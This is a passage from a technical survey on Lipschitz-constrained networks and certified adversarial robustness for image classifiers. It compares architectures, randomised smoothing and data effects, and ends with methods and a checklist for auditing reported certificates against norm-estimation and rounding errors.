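| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit annealing added to BRONet | +0.4 | 0.0 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| LipNeXt instead of BRONet, at similar size | +0.6 | +1.1 | +3.0 | no comparison |
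| More parameters in LipNeXt (four times as many; twice on ImageNet) | +2.0 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| Generated images added to BRONet | +7.7 | +8.9 | no comparison | +3.1 |
| Generated images added to LipNeXt (256 million parameters) | +6.0 | +7.1 | no comparison | no comparison |

On both CIFAR datasets, generated images raised certified accuracy more than the other changes combined. The comparison of LipNeXt with BRONet also includes a change of loss, because LipNeXt uses EMMA without logit annealing.

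The type of layer has a fairly small effect on certified accuracy, although many papers study it. Lai and colleagues put seven types of layer into the same network and trained each version with generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. LOT scored lowest, but it needed so much memory that they could use only two LOT layers instead of twelve. On ImageNet, their orthogonal layers added 0.5 points at a radius of 36/255, and a pooling layer that preserves length added another 0.5.

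The gain from generated images includes any effect of the extra computation, because on CIFAR each training step used 1,024 images instead of 256. The generated images also contain information from outside CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports that the generated images for an earlier record-holding network were filtered with a model trained on 940 million images. LipNeXt used the same images, so its 81.7% was not reached by learning from 50,000 photographs alone.

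Without generated images, enlarging a network can lower its certified accuracy. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters reduced its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. As the network grew further, its ordinary accuracy rose but its certified accuracy fell. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network's wide margins on its training images do not carry over to new images. With generated images, the 512-million-parameter network outperformed the 256-million-parameter one at every radius.

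On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, widening the network still helps. In tests on 400 of its classes at radius 1, LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 22.9% with 1,024 channels per layer, 26.2% with 2,048 and 30.0% with 4,096. Adding layers stopped helping sooner, with 26.9% at 64 layers and 26.8% at 128. A developer with a small dataset should therefore look for more data first, while one with a dataset like ImageNet can still gain from a wider network.

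### Randomised smoothing at the same radius

Randomised smoothing also gets its certificates from a Lipschitz constant. Let p(x) be the probability that a network chooses a given class after we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation η to every value of the input x. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns this probability into a score, mapping 0.5 to 0, 0.84 to about 1 and 0.977 to about 2. The key result, described by Brau and colleagues, is that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/η, whatever the network.

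A flat boundary shows where 1/η comes from. Suppose the network answers "cat" on one side of a plane, and x lies on that side at distance a from it. A noisy copy of x crosses the plane only if the noise in that direction exceeds a, so the probability of "cat" is Φ(a/η) and the score is a/η. The score changes by 1/η per unit of distance, which is the steepest slope any network can give.

Since each class's score has a constant of 1/η, the difference between two scores has a constant of at most 2/η. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified radius is

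(η/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which is the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved. With η = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is 0.32.

This constant depends only on the noise, so we don't have to multiply layer norms, and the underlying network can have any architecture. But we can only estimate the probabilities by sampling. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 noisy copies of an input to the same class, we can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993. This limits the certified radius to about 3.8η, or 0.95 for η = 0.25.

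On ImageNet, smoothing is clearly ahead. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5 in 2019. Hu and colleagues give no figure for LipNeXt at 0.5, but we can bound it, because certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. The model trained for radius 36/255 certifies 41.2% at that radius, so it certifies at most 41.2% at 0.5. The model trained for radius 1 has an accuracy of 41.0%, so it cannot certify more than that at any radius. Smoothing therefore leads by at least 7.8 points. According to Hu and colleagues, most evaluations of smoothing use at most 1,000 test images, but even with 500 the margin of error would be about 4.4 points, which is smaller than the lead. LipNeXt may still be the better choice when computation is limited or a small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable.

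Certified accuracy can be much higher in another norm without the guarantee being stronger. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, but this radius is in the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the input values. A change of Euclidean length r can have a 1-norm as large as √3072 · r, or about 55r, if it is spread evenly over all 3072 input values. A 1-norm radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.009.

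Lipschitz certificates have the same problem when converted to the max norm. A max-norm change of 2/255 can have a Euclidean length of 111/255, so certifying it requires a Euclidean radius of that size. The large BRONet has a certified accuracy of 42.5% at a Euclidean radius of 108/255, so it can certify at most that much at max-norm distance 2/255. STAPS, a method designed for the max norm, certifies 62.7% at that distance. Under actual attacks of this size, however, BRONet is more accurate, with 68.8% against 65.9% for STAPS. BRONet's low certified figure therefore comes largely from the conversion.

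### What tighter certificates could add

A loose bound on L leaves some robust predictions without a certificate. Attacks give an upper limit on how many. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the medium BRONet at the same Euclidean radii as its certificates, so we can sort the test images into four groups.

| Collection and radius | Certified | No certificate, but the attack fails | Correct, but the attack succeeds | Misclassified without an attack |
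|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 69.9% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 40.4% | 22.2% | 18.5% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 40.0% | 7.3% | 7.0% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 108/255 | 19.4% | 16.1% | 18.8% | 45.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | 29.2% | 7.1% | 4.7% | 59.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 108/255 | 12.3% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 59.0% |

A better certificate could help only the second group. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, a perfect method for checking this finished network would add at most 6.2 points to certified accuracy, and fewer if a stronger attack fooled some of these images. Ordinary mistakes lower certified accuracy by three times as much. At 108/255, the second group is larger than the group of mistakes, so loose certificates may be a major problem at that radius.

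With a loose bound, the loss also trains the network towards a larger lead than necessary. These figures do not include that effect, so a network trained with a tighter bound might gain more than the table shows.

### Expressive power

Researchers have long suspected that a Lipschitz limit prevents networks from representing good classifiers. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued that ReLU networks with limited layer norms cannot represent even simple functions such as |x| at full slope. In 2026, Chiron and colleagues still wrote that a rigid constraint often keeps a network from producing the margins that certificates need.

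Béthune and colleagues reply that the limit does not restrict the decision boundary. Their proof assumes each class occupies a closed region, one that includes its own edge. If the set of possible inputs is bounded, two such regions that do not overlap have a gap between them. A score with Lipschitz constant 1 can then separate them, however complicated their shapes.

The two positions are compatible. Rescaling the logits does not move the decision boundary, so the weakness of ReLU reduces the certified radius but does not rule out any boundary. Similarly, Chiron and colleagues' objection applies to L = 1 with the default loss scale, and a developer can remove that restriction by choosing a smaller scale.

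Béthune and colleagues' proof is about functions, so we also need to know whether networks can approximate those functions. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that networks with GroupSort can approximate any single-score function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded set as closely as we like. For any two inputs, one of these networks takes the desired values at both, as long as the values differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. Sorting lets a network compute the maximum or minimum of two scores without increasing the constant, so we can combine enough of these two-point solutions through maxima and minima to come close to the target function everywhere on the set.

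Brau and colleagues note that this theorem constrains layers in the max norm and does not immediately carry over to the Euclidean norm used for certificates. They also cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that residual networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate all such functions, even with ReLU. Both theorems cover only networks with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for networks that output a list of scores.

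In principle, networks with a single output are enough for classification. A separate network for each class can approximate that class's logit in the distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues. If the classes are at least 2ε apart, these networks give a pairwise certificate of ε minus the approximation error.

A smoothed classifier has scores with a known Lipschitz constant, and one such classifier reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. A classifier with Lipschitz scores can therefore reach that accuracy, although no network built from Lipschitz layers has done so. The obstacle on ImageNet must lie in the architectures or their training, not in the Lipschitz condition.

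A network can underfit even if its family of functions is rich enough. The theorems allow networks of any size, while a real network has a fixed size and structure. When Hu and colleagues removed the shifts that mix neighbouring positions in LipNeXt, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, although all its matrices were still orthogonal. The wrong function can also have the lowest loss. Losch and colleagues found over-smooth boundaries on the two crescents, but networks with the same kind of layers followed the crescents closely when trained with a steeper loss, so the over-smoothing came from the scale of the loss. Finally, training may stop before it reaches a good solution.

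On CIFAR-10, however, underfitting is not the main problem. Prach and Lampert trained two networks with Lipschitz constant 1 for 3,000 passes over the training data, without data augmentation and with a large offset in the loss. One, a plain network without convolutions, certified almost all training images at radius 1, about seven times the usual target of 36/255. Both networks did much worse on test images. They also trained another architecture twice, changing only a setting in the loss. One setting gave 93.2% accuracy but no certificates at 36/255, and the other gave 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. So far, networks built from these layers have not combined high accuracy with high certified accuracy.

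Lai and colleagues found that no training image had a lead above 2.0, even when they rewarded large leads more strongly. They interpret this as a sign of limited capacity. But a limit of 2.0 on the lead cannot explain why so many test images have no certificate at the usual target radius of 36/255, because a lead of 2 corresponds to a radius of about 1.4 when L is 1, ten times that target.

### Shortage of data

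If a network certifies nearly every training image but far fewer new ones, it may need more examples. Prach and Lampert trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, making more passes through the smaller sets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. They found similar growth on MNIST and CIFAR-100, except where certified accuracy was close to chance or 100%. More computation with the same images helped much less. After long training, networks with and without convolutions performed about equally well, so architecture mattered less than it does for ordinary accuracy.

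Generated images add less per doubling than this trend would suggest. Adding 4 million of them to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images doubles the dataset about 6.3 times. At 5 points per doubling, accuracy would rise by over 30 points, but LipNeXt with 256 million parameters gained 6.0, about one point per doubling. The generated images may be less informative than new photographs, gains may shrink as the dataset grows, or the network may be too small to use all the images. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, networks of fixed size also gained less and less from generated images, while their estimate for randomised smoothing kept rising.

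Prach and Lampert also proved that robust classification can need vastly more data than ordinary classification. In their example, an input has d values. Each of the first d − 1 is either +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. The last value is a tiny number whose sign equals the label, so an ordinary classifier can always predict the label from that value alone. An attacker can set it to zero with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to apply the rule to the other values. This is possible in principle, because small changes can't turn +1 into −1. But because the rule is arbitrary, the classifier can only guess the label of any combination missing from the training data.

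With 50,000 examples and d = 23, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and the training data cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can then exceed a robust accuracy of 50.6% on average over all rules. Each additional dimension doubles the number of examples needed.

A second theorem assumes that all inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and that some classifier is robust to max-norm changes of size δ. It shows that 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples (⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up) are then enough for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example to reach an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2. The proof divides the cube into boxes with sides of at most δ and shows that a new input probably shares its box with a training example. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 37 · 10^3072 images.

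Neither theorem gives the number of images we need, because real labels do not follow an arbitrary rule and real images do not fill the cube. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images, Prach and Lampert estimated that the dataset behaves as if it had about 28 dimensions. In that case, doubling the number of images brings the nearest one only 2.4% closer, and halving the distance takes about 270 million times as many images. They calculated that nearest neighbours at a distance of about 1 would require at least 10³¹ images. Copying the label of the nearest image is therefore impractical, but a network that learns more general patterns may need far fewer examples.

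Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 resembles their artificial example. They split the images into components along 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each, and trained networks on selected components only.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified at 36/255, training images | Certified at 36/255, test images |
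|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

An ordinary network classifies 85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly from directions that contain only 2% of the variance. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint but useful features, like the last value in the artificial example. A robust network cannot use these features, because a small perturbation can overwrite them. The 16 strongest directions survive perturbations but generalise poorly.

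The first row is the most direct evidence of a data shortage. The certified network loses 31 points between training and test images, while the ordinary network, which classifies all training images correctly, loses 6. The second row limits how much the faintest directions can explain, since an ordinary network reaches 91% without them. But that network may still rely on fairly faint signals among the first 512 directions.

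### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits the difference between a classifier's performance on its training data and on new data. A wide output margin gives no such limit for an unrestricted network, because the network can widen the margin by increasing its Lipschitz constant L. Béthune and colleagues prove that for networks with Lipschitz constant 1, the training loss converges to the loss on new data as the number of examples grows. They also prove a bound on the number of examples needed for a chosen accuracy when the classifier must keep a margin, which does not depend on the size of the network.

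A classifier with L = 1 can give two points different labels with margin m only if they are at least 2m apart. If all the points in a set are at least that far apart, it can label them in any way. Its capacity to memorise therefore depends on how many points fit into the input space at that spacing, not on how many parameters it has.

This number is finite but enormous. The corners of the cube of valid CIFAR-10 images are at least 1 apart, so a classifier with a margin of 0.5 can label all 2^3072 of them arbitrarily. In the LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10, larger networks did overfit. This contradicts, for practical amounts of data, Béthune and colleagues' suggestion that the bound lets developers train enormous networks without risking overfitting. The bound that Lai and colleagues use cannot show that more data helps, because it depends on the average length of the images, which does not shrink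 as the collection grows.

### Accuracy against radius

Even with unlimited data, accuracy and robustness at radius ε conflict if images of different classes lie less than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues discuss an earlier theoretical example in which every accurate classifier is fragile. They argue that image classification is different because the classes are far enough apart, at least in the datasets they measured.

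Prach and Lampert's training results support this view for CIFAR-10 at much larger radii. One network certified almost all training images at radius 1, which is possible only if the certified images from different classes are at least 2 apart. These images are therefore more than far enough apart to be certified at radius 36/255, though this does not prove that every new image will be.

Trained networks nevertheless show a strong trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness. The largest LipNeXt model reaches 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet when trained for radius 36/255 but only 41.0% when trained for radius 1, just as a smaller L lowers accuracy within one architecture. With limited data, a network can gain accuracy by using faint features, but it has to give them up to certify a larger radius. More data can improve both accuracy and robustness, so today's networks have not yet reached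 the limit set by the images. On CIFAR-10, generated images raised the accuracy of the LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%.

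## Checking that a reported certificate holds

Suppose a developer reports that a classifier has a certified accuracy of 70% at radius 36/255. Each certificate comes from a proven formula, the lead divided by a Lipschitz constant L, so any mistake must be in how someone applied it. The program may have used a value of L that is too small, or the computer may round numbers that the proof treats as exact. The reported percentage may also count the wrong images. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal these mistakes, because predictions don't depend on L.

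### Norm estimates that are too low

The usual bound on L is a product of layer norms, so an error in one norm affects every radius. Suppose power iteration stops when its estimate for one layer is still 5% below the true norm, and the other norms are correct. The computed L is then 0.95 times the correct bound, and every reported radius is 1/0.95, or about 1.053, times what it should be. An image with a reported radius of 36/255 has a proven radius of only 34.2/255.

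If the estimated Lipschitz constants of ten layers are each 5% too low, their product is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 times the correct value. Every certified radius is then 67% too large, and the accuracy reported as certified at 36/255 is certified only at 21.6/255.

If the layerwise product is loose enough, it remains a valid upper bound despite a small error of this kind. If the correct product is 25% above the true Lipschitz constant, a product that is 5% too low is still valid. Ten such errors make the bound invalid, because they multiply the product by 0.95^10 ≈ 0.599 and reduce it to about 0.75 times the true constant.

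Power iteration can also appear to have converged long before it has. Suppose a layer with 65,536 inputs scales one direction by 1 and all others by 0.95, and the starting vector contains every direction equally. The first two estimates are 0.9500008 and 0.9500010. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than one part in a million would stop here, with an estimate 5% too low. If it continued, the estimate would stay below 0.96 for 47 rounds and pass 0.99 only at the 61st.

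*How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (Prach, 2025) uses matrices of this type to study the worst case. For a network with 27 layers of this size, getting the error in the overall constant below 10% can take 1,000 rounds per layer, and getting it below 1% can take 10,000. These figures apply when the estimated eigenvalue is used as the layer's constant. Programs usually iterate on WᵀW and take the square root at the end, which halves the relative error, so about half as many rounds are enough. That is still far more than many training programs run. Prach suspects that trained networks often come close to the worst case, because training optimises the weights against the estimate. He also suspects that some papers have therefore overstated robustness, but does not name any.

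The same analysis also limits the error. If the starting vector has a component of at least T along the most-stretched direction, the relative error after k rounds is at most

(1 + ln(1/T² − 1)) / (2k).

A random starting vector with 65,536 entries has a component of at least 0.000004 in that direction with a probability of about 99.9%. After 1,000 rounds, the estimate is then at most 1.3% too low, and we can enlarge it to compensate. The starting vector has to be new, because one kept from training may have almost no component in that direction.

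Leino and colleagues call for running power iteration to convergence for the final calculation after training. Gram iteration is safer because its result is never below the true norm, however early it stops.

### Flaws in GloRo's reference code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo. Each flaw could make the program certify predictions that were not robust.

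One flaw was in power iteration, where the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length of each vector before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary size, but layers with very small weights can produce vectors shorter than 10⁻⁹, which the division leaves much too short. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the program computed a norm of 0.00000943, which is 5.7% too low.

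To show the consequences, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary network that classified handwritten digits (MNIST) with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network behaved as before, but the computed Lipschitz constants became far too small. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

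The reported figure was implausible even without an attack to disprove it. It was only 0.03 points below the network's ordinary accuracy, although nobody had trained the network for robustness. GloRo's own MNIST network, which Leino and colleagues trained for robustness, had a certified accuracy of 62.8% at the same radius.

A second flaw came from rounding. Tobler and colleagues built a network with one input and weights of about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ and −1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest numbers that 32-bit arithmetic can represent at full precision. The network predicts one class for positive inputs and the other for negative ones. GloRo's code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0, probably because the squares of such small numbers round to zero. It therefore certified every prediction at every radius, even at the decision boundary.

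The third flaw was in how the program handled ties. To find the strongest rival, it should leave out only the predicted class, but it left out every class whose logit equalled the highest one. If all logits were equal, no rival remained, and the program certified the prediction at any radius, although the correct radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found some for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

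They then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for checking proofs about code. They proved that if the program certifies an input's logits at radius ε, every input within ε of that input receives the same class. The program computes norms by Gram iteration and uses exact fractions throughout. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra and covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Computing the norms took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

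For normally trained networks, the two programs gave almost the same results. Certified accuracy was 0.01 points lower with the verified certifier than with GloRo's code on MNIST, and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10. The flaws therefore give little reason to doubt results that honest developers obtained with GloRo. They matter most when the supplier of a model benefits from a high certified accuracy.

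### Rounding inside the network

Even if a certifier computes exactly, its proof applies to an idealised network that does no rounding. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format), so the computer rounds after almost every operation.

Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If a computer adds 1,000 to an input x, the result stays the same as x rises and then jumps by 0.00006. Two neighbouring inputs on either side of such a jump can differ by as little as 0.000000000004. The slope between them is about 17 million, although the exact function has slope 1. Murray therefore concludes that a network running in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, since even the smallest change to the input can shift the output by a full rounding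 step. (Strictly speaking, a computer has only finitely many inputs, so some constant exists, but it is far too large to certify anything.)

Rounding errors can make a Lipschitz certificate false, even though such certificates usually underestimate the true distance to the decision boundary. Murray showed this on three networks with the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had verified. Each search started from a test image, crossed the boundary, and then repeatedly halved the distance back to look for a certified point close to a point with a different class. Murray found 30 false certificates for each network, at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and exact arithmetic confirmed that all of them were false.

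These radii are far too small to matter in practice. A second search, for altered images with whole-number brightness values, used the usual radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. It refuted none of the three ordinary networks' certificates.

That changed when Murray altered the networks' biases, the constants that each layer adds. In exact arithmetic the alterations almost cancel, so the predictions barely change, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In floating point, however, the alterations greatly increase rounding errors. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. It refuted 204 certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of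 the certified CIFAR-10 images. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because the rounding error does not shrink as two inputs move closer together. Murray instead keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and bounds the rounding error separately. For the predicted class c and each rival j, the certifier requires

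lead − L_cj · ε − E_x − E_ε > 0.

E_x bounds the rounding error in the computed lead at x, and E_ε bounds that error at every input within ε of x. The exact lead at x is at least the computed lead minus E_x. Moving the input by ε lowers the exact lead by at most L_cj · ε, and rounding at the new input can lower the computed lead by at most another E_ε. If the computed lead is 0.150, L_cj is 1 and ε is 0.141, the ordinary test passes with 0.009 to spare. If rounding errors can reach 0.005 at each input, the new test fails because the two errors can total 0.010.

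The certifier computes these error bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly the layer's norm and adds a new error that grows with the size of the numbers it processes. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

The extra requirement rejects all the false certificates that the searches found, but it also rejects some valid ones. The table shows certified accuracy for six networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics, and the two EMNIST collections contain handwritten characters. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the results to tighten the error bounds.

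| Collection | Radius | Accuracy | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, rounding bounded | Certified, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.9% | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
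| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.6% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The drop is below 4 points except on CIFAR-10, where it is 19 points. The bound on rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the lead required for a certificate grows with the target radius ε. CIFAR-10 images are long vectors and their target radius is small, so the rounding bound is large relative to the required lead. Network size does not explain the drop, because the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. Most of the lost certificates probably belong to images that are robust, since the search found no counterexample at this radius for the unaltered network.

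In 64-bit arithmetic, bounding the rounding error removed no certificates, so a developer who can accept slower computation can account for rounding without losing any. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, so it does not cover large designs such as BRONet and LipNeXt.

### Rounding inside the certifier

The program that computes the radius also rounds. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched just inside the computed radius for altered inputs that change the classifier's prediction. They found them for more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers, where the formula is exact and so leaves no room for rounding error, and for up to 15% of the inputs to a neural network on MNIST. In these tests, they measured the size of each change with ordinary rounded arithmetic.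 When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the size instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably correct for rounding error. The size of the error depends on the number of input values and operations, and Jin and colleagues could still attack some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the program stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Exact fractions also work but are slow. Murray computes the norms by Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven limit on the accumulated rounding error. For the CIFAR-10 network this took 20 seconds instead of many hours, and the norms were almost identical to the exact method's.

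### What an attack can prove

If an attack succeeds inside the certified radius of even one image, something is wrong, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the certificates hold. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which they hid by training the networks to resist standard attacks everywhere else. They then ran formal verification programs on these networks and found bugs in three well-established programs, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which had reported robustness as proven where a counterexample existed.

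An auditor can test a Lipschitz certification program in the same way, by giving it cases with known answers. These could include a linear classifier with an input at a known distance from the boundary, or an input with tied logits, which must get a radius of zero. In a ReLU network without biases, halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's should leave every radius unchanged. This rescaling test would have exposed the flaw behind the 98.42% figure.

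A supposed counterexample also needs checking, because rounding can make an altered image appear to lie inside the radius when it is just outside. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes strict rules for this. The altered input must satisfy the stated limits exactly, and the organisers run the network in a fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output meets the conditions only with a tolerance of 0.0001 does not count as evidence against another program's proof. A borderline case may still come out differently on another computer, so an auditor should use the software and number format in which the classifier will run.

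### Checklist

The checks below start with the radius of a single image and end with the number for the whole test set. Each is listed with the symptoms of a fault.

1. **Units and input normalisation.** Find out which units the radius uses and whether L includes the division by a standard deviation that often precedes the first layer. To test this, build that division into the first layer's weights. The network's predictions for the original pixels stay the same, so the radii should too. If they shrink, the program had left the division out. Another symptom is a certified accuracy that falls unusually slowly as the radius grows, because every reported radius is too large. Radii for other kinds of data need the same care. Murray's radius of 0.1 for HIGGS, for example, is in standard deviations of each measurement.

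2. **The factor √2 or the pairwise constants.** For a few images, divide the lead by the reported radius to recover the constant that the program used. It should be √2 L if L covers the whole list of logits, and 2L if L limits each logit separately. With pairwise constants, use the rival that determines the radius and compare the result with the constant for that pair. If the result is L itself, the radii are 41% too large in the first case and twice as large as they should be in the second. The same comparison reveals a program that divides the logits by a temperature but forgets to divide L.

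3. **The loss offset.** Many losses subtract an offset from the correct class's logit during training, and the test program must not do this. Replace the labels with random ones and run the program again. If any logit changes, the program is using the answers. An offset left in place usually makes the classifier look worse than it is, but one with the wrong sign makes it look better. In either case, certified accuracy at radius zero may differ from ordinary accuracy.

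4. **Norms bounded from above.** Recompute the norms with Gram iteration or another method that cannot underestimate them. A computed L that rises with more rounds of power iteration, or with a new random start, was too low. So was any L that is smaller than a slope found by search, which would mean a tightness above 100%. A constant of zero for a network that predicts more than one class is always wrong.

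5. **Misclassified images.** Certified accuracy must count only images that the network classifies correctly. The CIFAR-10 network that Tobler and colleagues tested had certificates for 46.1% of images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified. If a program counts every certificate, its figure approaches 100% as the radius approaches zero, when it should approach the ordinary accuracy.

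6. **The test set.** Check how many images the figure is based on and how the developer chose them. For a certified accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 4 points with a random sample of 500. Percentages that are all multiples of 0.2 suggest a sample of 500. When two classifiers are close, compare them on the same images and count those that only one of them certifies.

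7. **An attack at the same radius.** Accuracy under attack must lie between certified accuracy and ordinary accuracy. For GloRo's CIFAR-10 network at 36/255, the three figures were 58.4% certified, 69.2% under attack and 77.0% without an attack. Accuracy under attack below certified accuracy proves a fault. The totals can also be in the right order while some certificates are false, so check whether the attack succeeded on any image that the program had certified. If it succeeded well inside the radius, the likely cause is a wrong constant, wrong units or unusually large rounding errors in the network. If it succeeded only at the very edge, ordinary rounding is the more likely cause.
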